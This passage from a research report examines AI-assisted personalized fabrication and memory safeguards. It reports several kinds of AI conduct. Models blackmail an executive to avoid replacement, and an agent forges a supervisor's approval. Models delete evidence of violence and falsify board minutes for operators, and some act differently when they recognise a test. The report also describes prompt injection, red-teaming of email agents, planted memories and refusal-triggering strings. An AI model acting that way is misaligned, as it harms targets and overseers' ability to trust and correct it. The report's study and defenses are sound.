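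Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools, and he guessed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it made them up when it couldn't open the page. If so, this was an error like Stephen Aarons's invented witnesses, not personalized fabrication. It was also easier to correct than the agent's attack, because a named reporter apologized and an editor withdrew the article, while the only person who could answer for the agent was anonymous.

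### Blackmail with a true secret

Laboratory tests had already shown that agents might use personal information against someone who stood in their way. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described an experiment in which 16 models each played Alex, an assistant that monitored a fictional company's email. In the main version, the researchers told the model to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was abandoning this goal, that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to replace the model at 5 p.m., and that he was having an affair.

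The researchers made blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached. In another version, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities. The researchers ran each version 100 times with each model. The table shows how often some of the models blackmailed Kyle.

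| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a conflict nor replacement. In the main version, telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate only to 37%.

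These results show that the models would use personal data as leverage, but not that they would invent it. The mailbox already contained a true and damaging secret, so the models didn't need to make one up. Running the test without the affair would show whether they would fabricate a secret.

One run did include a falsehood. Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Kyle's wife about the affair in an email that posed as an automated security alert and falsely claimed that company policy required the notice. This was a small personalized fabrication, because the fake alert would have had little effect if the affair had not been real.

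### Later models

Anthropic's newer models do much better on this test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 showed none of the harmful behavior. They also trained the older Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced its average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting.

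A model may also behave well partly because it recognizes the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing an evaluation. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, still far below the 2025 rates.

Lynch and colleagues also tested recent models from several developers in new fictional scenarios. In one, a user wanted to influence a fellow board member's vote. Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file about the colleague's undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate and drafted a veiled threat that it described as "entirely deniable." Here too the secret was true, but this time the user had asked for damaging material.

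Another run came closer to framing someone. Gemini was working as a cybersecurity agent supervised, in the story, by Priya. Before boarding a flight, she told it to deploy whatever would make the company harder to attack. It deployed unauthorized security procedures, forged her name as the approver and tried to create a record of approval after the fact. If the changes had caused damage, the records would have made her look responsible. Her broad instruction would also have made the false approval more believable.

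This is one transcript from a search designed to find failures, so it doesn't show how often a model would blame a person for its own actions. Kutasov and colleagues' tests include one on "framing for crimes," but the 22% and 3% rates also cover blackmail and research sabotage. Neither publication gives a separate rate for falsely blaming someone.

### Instructions from outsiders

Prompt injection is possible because a model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one sequence of text. Software can mark which part came from the user, but the model may still follow an instruction in an email or on a web page. The agent then carries out the instruction with the user's permissions, so the outsider who wrote it may be able to use the user's mailbox without stealing a password. The outsider could then take details from the mailbox for a false message and send it from the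 user's real account.

Shapira and colleagues tested how outsiders could influence agents that had real email accounts, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. They impersonated people, pressured the agents in conversation and tried to plant instructions in files and the agents' memories. The agents sometimes obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and could be fooled by false identities. Shapira and colleagues also report that agents shared libelous claims with each other.

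A false claim about someone could therefore spread among agents before any person reads it. A receiving agent that stored the claim in its long-term memory might later repeat it to its owner as fact. The owner might then trust the claim more than a message from a stranger, even though a stranger could have started it.

Outsiders can sometimes manipulate an agent without hidden instructions. In one test, a researcher who was not the agent's owner gave it a fictional password to keep secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after she approved the step twice, it reset its mail account and lost access to its mail.

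The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. Shapira and colleagues ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people contact an agent directly, and some of their agents had almost unlimited control of their machines. An ordinary email assistant should be harder to take over. But the risk isn't limited to experimental software. Gemini leaked personal details by email in the audit by Jarin and colleagues, which included adversarial triggers.

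Planted text could also stop an assistant from checking a fabrication. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research the attack on him, they often stopped partway, which he attributed to safety filters. Two commenters on his third post said Claude was refusing because people had filled the Rathbun agent's GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes it refuse to continue. If they are right, strangers were preventing other people's assistants from reading the evidence.

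### Operators who want a false record

If a model will follow dishonest instructions, a malicious operator doesn't need to trick it. In *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026), 16 models monitored messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, under instructions to obey its chief executive and protect profits. An employee discovered fraud, went to confront the chief executive and then wrote that he was trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the model that he had dealt with the employee "permanently" and asked it to delete the man's messages.

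The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large did so every time and wrote that they were concealing wrongdoing. GPT-5.2 called for help in all ten of its runs, and neither of the two tested Claude models deleted anything. Deleting a message removes a record that could have exposed a false alibi, even though it doesn't invent anything.

Some models also wrote false records. In a scenario by Lynch and colleagues, a founder named Marcus was closing his startup and wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. Grok 4.3 changed the board minutes to say that the directors had approved the payment. GPT-5.5 removed the payment from a list of assets in one run but refused to invent the board's approval.

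DeepSeek V4 created or altered records that could hide evidence against Marcus in all 20 of its runs, and Grok 4.3 did so in 19. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. These figures aren't a fair ranking, because Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario mainly with other models. The results still show that a dishonest operator's success depends heavily on the choice of model, and Rathbun's operator could switch models freely.

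### Ordinary harassment or a catastrophic risk

Shambaugh called the attack an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper." Code he approves runs on a very large number of computers. Rathbun's contribution was only a small speed improvement, but pressuring a maintainer in the same way could help someone get malicious code into widely used software. Shambaugh also argued that one person with a hundred agents could defame thousands of people, and that such attacks would seriously threaten the social order within a generation or two.

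The worst case would be an agent that discredited the people responsible for controlling it. In Anthropic's experiment, the blackmail target was the executive who planned to shut the model down. An agent might fabricate evidence of corruption against a regulator, or against an engineer who wanted to stop a dangerous system, for the same purpose. The target's personal history would help it choose an accusation that fitted their real travel, finances and friendships.

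There are good reasons to doubt that current systems could cause a catastrophe this way. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people." A scenario chosen for that effect is a poor guide to how often such behavior will occur, though that doesn't make the results false. Officials also faced false accusations long before AI, and they often have lawyers and colleagues who can answer them.

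When attacks take few resources, an attacker can harm many people more easily than take control of an institution. Suppose each attack has a 2% chance of driving its target out of a job. Attacks on 1,000 people would then succeed against about 20 of them, which would be a serious social harm. But if any one of three officials could stop a dangerous system, an attacker would have to remove all three. If the attacks were independent, the chance of success would be 2% × 2% × 2%, or one in 125,000.

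Real attacks might not be independent, since one false report of a conspiracy could get all three officials suspended together. An attacker could also try again, although people might be more skeptical after a failed forgery. If only one official had the authority to act, the attacker's chance would be 2% rather than one in 125,000. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether someone else can take over when an official is under suspicion.

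So far, the evidence mainly suggests that AI makes ordinary harassment easier. The Rathbun attack took little effort, persuaded some readers and did not change the decision it was about. Shambaugh recognized that an AI agent had written it, understood the technology and spent hours writing a reply the same day. Someone without that knowledge or time could suffer much more, even if few other people noticed.

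A catastrophe would be more plausible where an institution acts on an accusation before checking it, for example by suspending an inspector two days before a decision to shut down a dangerous system.

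## Limits on what data a system can reach

A stranger who hijacks an agent can use only the data that the agent can reach. If the agent can open its user's hotel bookings but nothing else in her mailbox, the stranger can learn where she has stayed but not who her doctor is. Developers can give the model all the data and rely on it to use the data properly, or they can build software that withholds any data a task doesn't need.

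### Contextual integrity

In a 2004 law review article, Helen Nissenbaum set out the principle of contextual integrity, which is that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to inform a specialist but not the patient's employer. No fixed list of secrets can capture this, because the same fact may be necessary in one message and harmful in another. An assistant with long-term memory therefore has to judge which facts are appropriate to include every time it writes to someone for its user.

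In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models judge which personal details to share in a given task. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal attributes each, such as incomes and health conditions. Each model received all of a person's attributes as memories and wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. GPT-5 had labeled the attributes as necessary or inappropriate for each task while simulating three attitudes to privacy, from strict to unconcerned. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

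The middle column of the table shows the share of attributes that a model revealed inappropriately at least once in five attempts at each task.

| Model | Revealed inappropriately | Necessary attributes shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
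| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These are worst-case figures. Each attribute was off limits in about 26 tasks on average, so five attempts at each task gave a model about 130 chances to reveal it. A leak rate of 0.2% per chance would produce GPT-5's 25% figure. But each message had about 84 attributes to avoid, so even that low rate would put an inappropriate detail in roughly one message in six. Leaks also add up with use. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40.

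The models often chose the right subject but shared unnecessary details about it. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial details but also revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. When prompted to be more careful, it shared fewer of both. *CI-Work*, a test of simulated office agents, found violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%, and more useful agents often had higher rates.

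Training may reduce oversharing more than prompting does. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that kept a small model's rate of oversharing on the CIMemories benchmark below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes models that began to overshare after seemingly harmless training to be helpful.

A model could score perfectly on these tests and still help with a false alibi, because contextual integrity concerns who receives information, not whether it is true. An employee who tells his manager about his father's hospital visit is sharing information in a normal way, even if the visit didn't happen that day.

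### When memories distort answers

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested how memories about a user affect the answers that the user reads. They gave 18 models 500 questions, each with 4 to 16 memories. In 200 cases, the question was about one part of the user's life, and memories from another part were irrelevant to it. In another 200, a stored belief or trait might lead the model to agree with the user instead of answering accurately (sycophancy). Models answered each of these 400 questions three times and failed a question if any answer misused a memory. The last 100 questions tested whether models used relevant memories.

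| Model | Used irrelevant memories | Sycophancy | Failed to use relevant memories fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the failure rates don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 used relevant memories almost perfectly and ignored most irrelevant ones, so a model can stay on the subject without losing its memories of the user.

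A sycophantic assistant that has stored a user's belief in a false rumor may repeat the rumor back as fact. This isn't personalized fabrication if nobody intends it, but someone who wanted to deceive the user could exploit it by getting the rumor into the assistant's memory once.

### Withholding data from the model

An assistant can't leak data it never stored. A user can turn memory off or leave a mailbox unconnected, and some systems could follow a rule such as "Do not retain the user's health information." In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested rules like this on MilaMem, a prototype memory system, by having a language model screen each fact before storage. Without screening, the system could recall everything. With screening, it recalled at most 15.6% of the prohibited facts, but it also lost 15.5% of the facts it was allowed to keep.

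Software can also keep separate memories for separate parts of life and load only the one that a task needs. A forger who hijacked an assistant doing office work would then find coworkers' names but no medical history. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested a weaker version on seven models. They sorted memories under headings such as health and employment but still showed the model all of them, so the headings give no protection against an intruder. On PersistBench, the use of irrelevant memories fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points from about 56%, and models used relevant memories slightly better, but sycophancy hardly changed.

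Actually withholding memories has a larger effect and a larger drawback. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories worded similarly enough to the question, the strictest setting cut the use of irrelevant memories from 50% to zero but raised failures to use relevant ones from 20% to 97%. Using a separate model to select the memories worked better, cutting irrelevant use to 31% while failures on relevant memories rose from 19% to 27%. Some facts are hard to categorize. A father's hospital appointment could belong under health, family or the user's work schedule.

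Goel and colleagues got a better balance with a rule that released sensitive information only when the task clearly needed it. With MilaMem, the share of messages containing a leak fell from 57.6% to 31.8%, while the share rated helpful fell only from 74.9% to 70.1%. But a language model applied the rule, and almost a third of messages still contained a leak. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking who may receive a memory before the model sees it. Ordinary software can do this reliably if someone has already labeled the memory with its permitted audience, which is often the hard part.

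Access can also be temporary. An agent seeking a hotel refund might get one hour's permission to read messages from that hotel. If the mail service enforces these limits, instructions planted in an email can't widen them, and an intruder who arrives the next day can't use the expired permission. Such narrow permissions suit specific tasks better than open-ended ones like Woodward's tire purchase, where Gemini found useful facts in photos he probably wouldn't have thought to select. Frequent permission requests may also lead people to approve them without reading them. The software also has to delete what the assistant has already copied into its memory, because withdrawing access doesn't erase it.

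### Expiry and deletion

Expiry automatically deletes data after a set period. It protects old secrets better than it prevents fabrication, because the most convincing details are often recent. The employee's hospital excuse, for example, used an appointment from two weeks earlier, which a one-year limit would not have deleted.

Asking an assistant to delete a fact often fails. Goel and colleagues tested five memory systems by telling an assistant to forget facts it had just shown it knew. The assistant stopped revealing 47% of the facts with MilaMem, 19% with Letta and none with the other three. Requests to change a fact succeeded at most 3.7% of the time, where success required answers that depended on the fact to change as well. The systems are components for developers, not finished products, and the researchers' connecting software omitted one system's command for deleting a record by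 its number. A company can also give users a delete button that doesn't depend on a model understanding the request.

Even when MilaMem successfully deletes a memory, it only hides it from search and keeps it in a log, where an intruder might still find it. Full deletion has to cover the original record, any summaries or inferences made from it and eventually the backups. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT leaked data after deletion, which suggests that commercial assistants don't always delete data fully either.

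Deletion can also hurt an innocent person accused on the basis of a forged screenshot, who may need the real conversation to show what the forger added or left out. A short expiry period would keep a forger from using that conversation, but it would also delete the accused person's evidence.

### Processing on the device and separate stores

If the model runs on the user's own phone or computer, the user's messages don't have to go to an AI company, where a thief could steal them or an employee could read them. But anyone who can unlock the device can still use the assistant, and planted instructions that reach the assistant can still manipulate it. Models that fit on a phone are weaker than the largest ones, but this offers little reassurance, since the small models in Czybik and colleagues' phishing experiment ran on the researchers' own hardware. A company that can't see its users' data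 is also less likely to notice when someone uses an assistant for fabrication.

In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, the security expert Schneier (2025) proposes keeping personal data in a store separate from the AI systems that use it. The store could hold many kinds of data, and different companies' models could read from it. The user would decide who could see which parts, and could quickly withdraw access and check who had looked. The store would also have to resist people who tried to read or alter its contents, prove that its data was accurate and be easy to use. Schneier argues that this separation would let security specialists protect data better without waiting for AI companies. He discloses that he works on this kind of technology at the company Inrupt.

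The proposal would make access to data easier to control, but it would not limit what a model writes once it has the data. A single store of someone's messages, purchases and inferred preferences would also be an attractive target for intruders. An intruder could add a false appointment, and the fabrication would then have a source that looked authoritative.

However, Schneier's requirement for proof of accuracy could help the audience. If a hospital digitally signed its appointment records, the manager could ask for the signed record for that day. The employee could show a genuine record from two weeks earlier, but changing its date would invalidate the signature. This would work only if hospitals issued such records and managers asked for them. Many people would also reasonably object to proving a family illness to their employer.

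### Tagging memories by origin

A memory system can label each entry as stated, inferred or generated. Suppose an assistant reads an email confirming a hospital appointment on March 3, guesses that the user is worried about his father, and drafts an excuse claiming that the user was at the hospital on March 17. It might label the appointment date as stated, the worry as inferred, and the March 17 claim as generated. Without labels, the assistant could later retrieve the March 17 claim and mistake it for a fact about the user.

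Labels would also help with unintended errors. In the pilot by Sun and colleagues, models kept inferences about a user even after receiving contradictory information. With labels, software could automatically discard an inferred entry when a stated one contradicted it.

A label records where a memory came from, not whether it is true. If the employee lied to the assistant that he was at the hospital on March 17, "stated" would still be the correct label. The label should therefore also record who made the statement, since a claim in a stranger's email deserves less trust than one from the user. This distinction matters when someone plants false memories. In Goel and colleagues' tests, MilaMem's answers resisted only 40% of planted memories without protection. Screening memories before storage raised this to 85%.

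Memory systems often merge several entries into a summary. If the merged entry drops its labels, a stranger's claim can look like an established fact. Goel and colleagues list this risk but did not test for it. When they asked assistants to report what their memories contained and where it came from, the assistants scored between 65.9% and 84%, so a user who relies on an assistant's own account may get an incomplete answer. A page that displays the stored labels directly would be safer.

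### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

An agent is especially dangerous when it can read private data, receive content from strangers and send information out. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that prompt injection can then make the agent collect private data and send it to the attacker. An ordinary email assistant has all three properties, because it can read and send the user's email and anyone can send it a message.

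Untrusted content can also come from add-on software. Tech Policy Press' *Building trust infrastructure for agentic AI* reports that researchers found that 12% to 20% of add-on skills for OpenClaw and similar agents were intentionally harmful. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker making 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

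Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of the three properties in a session unless a person supervises it. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's and also covers changes the agent makes, such as placing an order.

| Property removed | How an email agent might do it | What this achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Read mail only from trusted senders | Most planted instructions never reach the model | The agent misses mail from new contacts, and a trusted sender's account may be hijacked |
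| Private data | Work without the user's mailbox | A hijacked agent has little to steal | The agent can't use the user's history |
| Outside communication | Send only to trusted recipients or after a person approves | Stolen data can't easily leave | Approval takes time, and people may approve without reading |

The rule is much better at preventing data theft than fabrication. Meta says it doesn't cover less serious results of planted instructions, such as misinformation in the agent's response. But a false answer built from the user's own mail is tailored disinformation, and an agent can produce one with only access to private data and exposure to untrusted content. For example, a planted email could make the agent tell its user that her surgeon had canceled Thursday's operation, without the agent sending anything to anyone else.

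An agent can also fabricate without private data. The MJ Rathbun agent apparently had none when it attacked Scott Shambaugh, so it probably satisfied the Rule of Two. The rule would not have required a person to approve each post, though such a requirement would have given the agent's operator a chance to stop the attack.

### Data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes several of these limits legal duties. Under purpose limitation, an organization must collect personal data for specific purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Under data minimization, it may use only the data necessary for those purposes. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate and must not keep it longer than necessary. People can demand that the organization correct errors and, in many circumstances, erase their data, with exceptions such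 as data needed for legal claims.

These rules are hard to apply to assistants. If the stated purpose is to help with whatever the user asks, almost any use of the mailbox seems compatible with it. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that agents challenge the law's assumptions about consent and purpose limitation because they pursue open-ended goals and create their own ways of working. The duty of accuracy is also hard to meet if a request to correct one fact rarely changes everything that depends on it, as in Goel and colleagues' tests.

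*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), detailed guidance from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), lists measures such as separate compartments for memory, strict retention periods and turning off memory storage. The guidance is for organizations and doesn't cover people's use of agents at home.

Other regulators are at an earlier stage. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026 that is explicitly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. Gillham and Luo's *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the report raises concerns about purpose creep, in which an agent gradually uses data for more than the original task. On December 4, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that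 the Irish regulator had been in contact in recent weeks with several global technology companies about such products. The Irish regulator takes the lead in supervising these companies for the whole EU.

Public information has some protection too. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, released for consultation in July 2026, recommend that companies collecting web data to train models use reliable sources, record the date and validate the data. But the draft concerns training, and an agent that looks someone up on request raises a different problem.

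The GDPR also exempts what individuals do in purely personal or household activities. A man who asks an assistant to search his own mailbox for a hospital appointment is probably exempt, but the company that provides the assistant is not. A former partner who keeps old messages is usually exempt too. Publishing fabricated messages openly online would normally fall outside the exemption, but only after other people have seen them.

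### Intruders, insiders and public sources

| Limit | Against an intruder or hijacked agent | Against a user inventing an alibi |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Leaves less to find | He can supply the details himself |
| Separate memories | Confines the intruder to one part of the user's life | He can open all of them |
| Access for one task | Keeps most data closed most of the time | He grants the access |
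| Expiry and deletion | Removes older details | Recent details usually remain |
| Processing on the device | Removes the company's copy as a target | No effect |
| Separate store | Lets the user see and withdraw access, but puts more data in one place | Helps only if the audience asks for proof |

An outsider who wants to tailor disinformation to a user faces the same obstacles as an intruder, unless the user's details are already public. Limits on data access don't restrain a company that deceives its own users, because the company controls the software that applies them. Storing the data outside the company's control would help somewhat, since the user could see what the company's model had read.

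None of these limits affect what another person already knows. The documented cases of framing and false alibis seem to have relied on such knowledge, so stricter limits on assistants would probably not have prevented any of them.

These limits don't cover public sources either. People can reduce what an agent finds there by deleting old posts and asking data brokers to remove their details. Such precautions did not protect Shambaugh, whose code contributions were public because the project was public.

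## Measuring whether models can and will do it

When limits on data access don't stop a fabrication, the outcome depends on whether the model can write a believable one and whether it will. Researchers have to measure ability and willingness separately, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal.

For a single request,

chance of success = chance that the model agrees × chance that the audience believes the result

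Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time and the audience believes 60% of what the model writes. One request succeeds 12% of the time. But the asker can reword the request and try again, and the audience never sees the refusals. If the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one agreement and a 40% chance of success. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain, the asker may be able to remove the refusals.

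### Refusals of tailored disinformation

For *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), Zugecova, Macko and colleagues had six models write PerDisNews, a collection of 2,268 news articles supporting six false claims, such as that planes spray chemtrails. They specified no particular readers in a third of the requests, named a group such as students or European conservatives in another third, and named a group and described it in detail in the rest.

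The models refused less often as the requests became more personalized. The published refusal rates are 5.2% for requests that mentioned no group, 4.5% for those that gave a group's name and 3.5% for those that gave its description. These add up to about 13%, which matches the overall refusal rate for the six models, so they are probably percentages of all 2,268 articles. If so, the models refused about 15.6%, 13.5% and 10.5% of the requests of each kind, respectively.

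Zugecova and colleagues conclude that personalization effectively works as a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to disregard its safety training. The evidence for this is fairly thin. By their main count, Google's Gemma 2 refused 66% of its requests and no other model refused more than 7%, so the drop in refusals mostly reflects how one model behaved, and they acknowledge that something else, such as prompt length, may have caused it. They also chose broad groups for ethical reasons, so an article written for rural readers contained no true details about any particular person.

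In a multilingual follow-up, *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, Macko (2026) collected 17,280 texts from 16 open-weight models in ten languages. Refusal messages were most common in English, at 19% of texts, and least common in Hungarian, at 5%. Newer models often refused less than older ones. The rate was 32% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but 1% for Llama 3.3 at the same size. Half of the requests asked for text opposing the false claim, so these are not refusal rates for disinformation alone.

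Macko mainly measured how well the models tailored their texts and how easily software could detect those texts. The main results don't compare refusals with and without personalization, but Macko cites a 2025 study by Leite and colleagues that does. It used 150 distinct personas and found that models refused less often with personalization in all four languages it covered. A persona is closer to a real individual than a group such as "students" is, but giving a model a persona is not the same as giving it access to someone's email.

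### When memories make a request look innocent

Intent legitimation is a failure in which harmless memories about a user lead a model to read a harmful request as innocent. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes hiking. A model without memory refuses her harmful request about fire, but a model that remembers she likes hiking assumes the request is about campfires and answers it. The model's memories about her are true, and nobody has tampered with them.

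The PS-Bench benchmark uses chat histories for ten invented people. The researchers combined five models with five memory systems and gave them harmful requests in eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and privacy. For each request, the memory system supplied three memories. The control used the same general instructions with no memories. A program judged whether each answer gave harmful help, and the attack success rate is the percentage that did.

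| Model | Without memory | With memory, lowest of five systems | With memory, highest of five systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% | 30.9% |

Guo and colleagues report that memory raised attack success rates by 15.8% to 243.7% in relative terms. The low end is an increase of 3.7 percentage points, for GPT-4o-mini with the memory system that raised its rate least. The high end is an increase of 21.9 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the system that raised its rate most. GPT-4o-mini already gave harmful help with nearly a quarter of requests when it had no memory, so its small increase doesn't show that it is safe.

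Any extra text might distract a model from the harm in a request, and the main comparison can't rule this out because the control had no other text in place of the memories. A second experiment makes distraction less likely. The researchers added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, and harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme.

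Guo and colleagues also reworded the requests to fit each person's life. The rewording made little difference to a model without memory but sharply increased harmful answers from a model with memory. The increase was largest for Deborah, who had lost close relatives and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. It was small for Evan, whose chats were mostly about daily routines.

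PS-Bench has no category for forging evidence or framing someone, but personalized fabrication may be especially prone to intent legitimation, because the same memory can supply the details and make the request look honest. If an employee's mailbox shows that his father was in the hospital two weeks ago, a request for a message about another hospital visit looks ordinary. An assistant that doesn't know where the employee was on the day of the claimed visit can't tell whether the message is true, and refusing all such requests would deny help to people whose parents really are sick.

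A test of willingness would therefore need to control what the model can know. In some requests, the user could admit that the visit never happened. In others, the calendar could contain a concert ticket for the same afternoon. A model that helps with these requests does so despite evidence of a lie, whereas helping without such evidence shows nothing about its willingness to deceive.

To reduce intent legitimation, Guo and colleagues had the agent look for memories that might excuse a request, then remind the model not to use them that way. This lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini by an average of 27.4% across three memory systems. With two of them, the rate fell below its level without memory, so the reminder probably made the model more cautious in general. With the third, the model's score on questions that required memory dropped by about a fifth.

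Memories can also affect which actions an agent takes without asking the user. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that agents' notes from harmless sessions led them to take irreversible actions in later simulated tasks without consulting the user, and to skip safety checks. Some notes applied more broadly than what the user had said. An agent with a note that its user dislikes approval requests might therefore send a false message that the user would have stopped if asked. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), which gave agents misleading memories, the agents accepted stored justifications such as "urgent request" and acted without questioning whether the action was safe.

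### Memories planted on purpose

A user can also exploit intent legitimation deliberately. In *Beyond Similarity* (June 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested cases in which a user first told an assistant about an invented role or project and later made a harmful request that seemed to belong to it. They used six models, four memory systems (including OpenClaw's) and 750 samples based on PS-Bench.

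| Model | Attack success without memory | Attack success with memory, range across four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.0% | 33.6% to 42.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 5.0% | 18.0% to 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 16.8% to 29.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 2.0% | 8.3% to 11.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 11.2% to 14.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.5% to 22.0% |

Zhang and colleagues write that average attack success rose from 3.9% without memory to between 18.2% and 24.6% with it, depending on the memory system. Their results for individual models give slightly different averages, 3.1% without memory and 19.4% to 23.1% with it, but support the same conclusion. GPT-5.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 would have received perfect scores if the researchers had tested them only without memory.

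Rates from the two studies aren't comparable. GPT-4o-mini without memory gave harmful help with 2.5% of requests in this study and 23.1% in the one by Guo and colleagues, who used different software to judge the answers. The change within each study is more informative than either rate alone.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called MemGate. Memory software usually turns the request and each memory into vectors and selects the memories most similar to the request, using the same kind of cosine measure as authorship verification. This can select a memory that shares a subject with the request but shouldn't influence the answer. MemGate is a small neural network that adjusts the memory's vector before the final selection. For a request with vector q and a memory with vector v, it produces a mask g, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and calculates

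adjusted similarity = (q · v′) ÷ (|q| × |v′|)

v′ is v with each number multiplied by the matching number in the mask g. A mask value near 0 suppresses a feature that made the memory look relevant for the wrong reason. The network learned from 1,640 synthetic examples, each containing a request, a suitable memory and an unsuitable one. Using the network doesn't require any change to the language model.

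With GPT-4o-mini and OpenClaw, MemGate cut attack success from 16.8% to 4.4%. It also raised the score on a test of useful memory from 38.9 to 40.8 and added about an eighth of a second to a typical search. Sycophancy fell only from 33.5% to 31.5%.

MemGate would probably do less against personalized fabrication, because it favors memories that suit the request, and a father's real hospital appointment suits a request for a hospital excuse. The mask might stop an invented project from being used to justify an unrelated crime, but it would still let through the names of the ward and the doctor.

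### A test of data uplift

Refusal studies can't show whether anyone would believe the result. The experiment still missing is one that varies only the model's access to a real person's history and so measures data uplift directly:

data uplift = share of fabrications believed with personal history − share believed with public information only

Researchers could recruit adults who agree to give a model access to their mailboxes, calendars and past chats. Each volunteer would approve some harmless false claims, such as having had coffee with a particular colleague on a Tuesday in March, and list similar events that really happened. The model would write supporting messages for each false claim, once using the volunteer's history and once using only what it could find online. Both versions would need the same instructions and number of attempts.

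People who know the volunteer would judge whether they believed the messages, and so would trained investigators, who would have a fixed amount of time and some records that the model had not seen. Friends are more likely to notice a wrong tone or an unlikely meeting, while investigators know how to check a date or a location. Both groups would also judge genuine messages for comparison. Judges who believed 60% of the fabrications and 62% of the genuine messages would be close to guessing, but if they believed 95% of the genuine ones, they would be telling the two apart fairly well.

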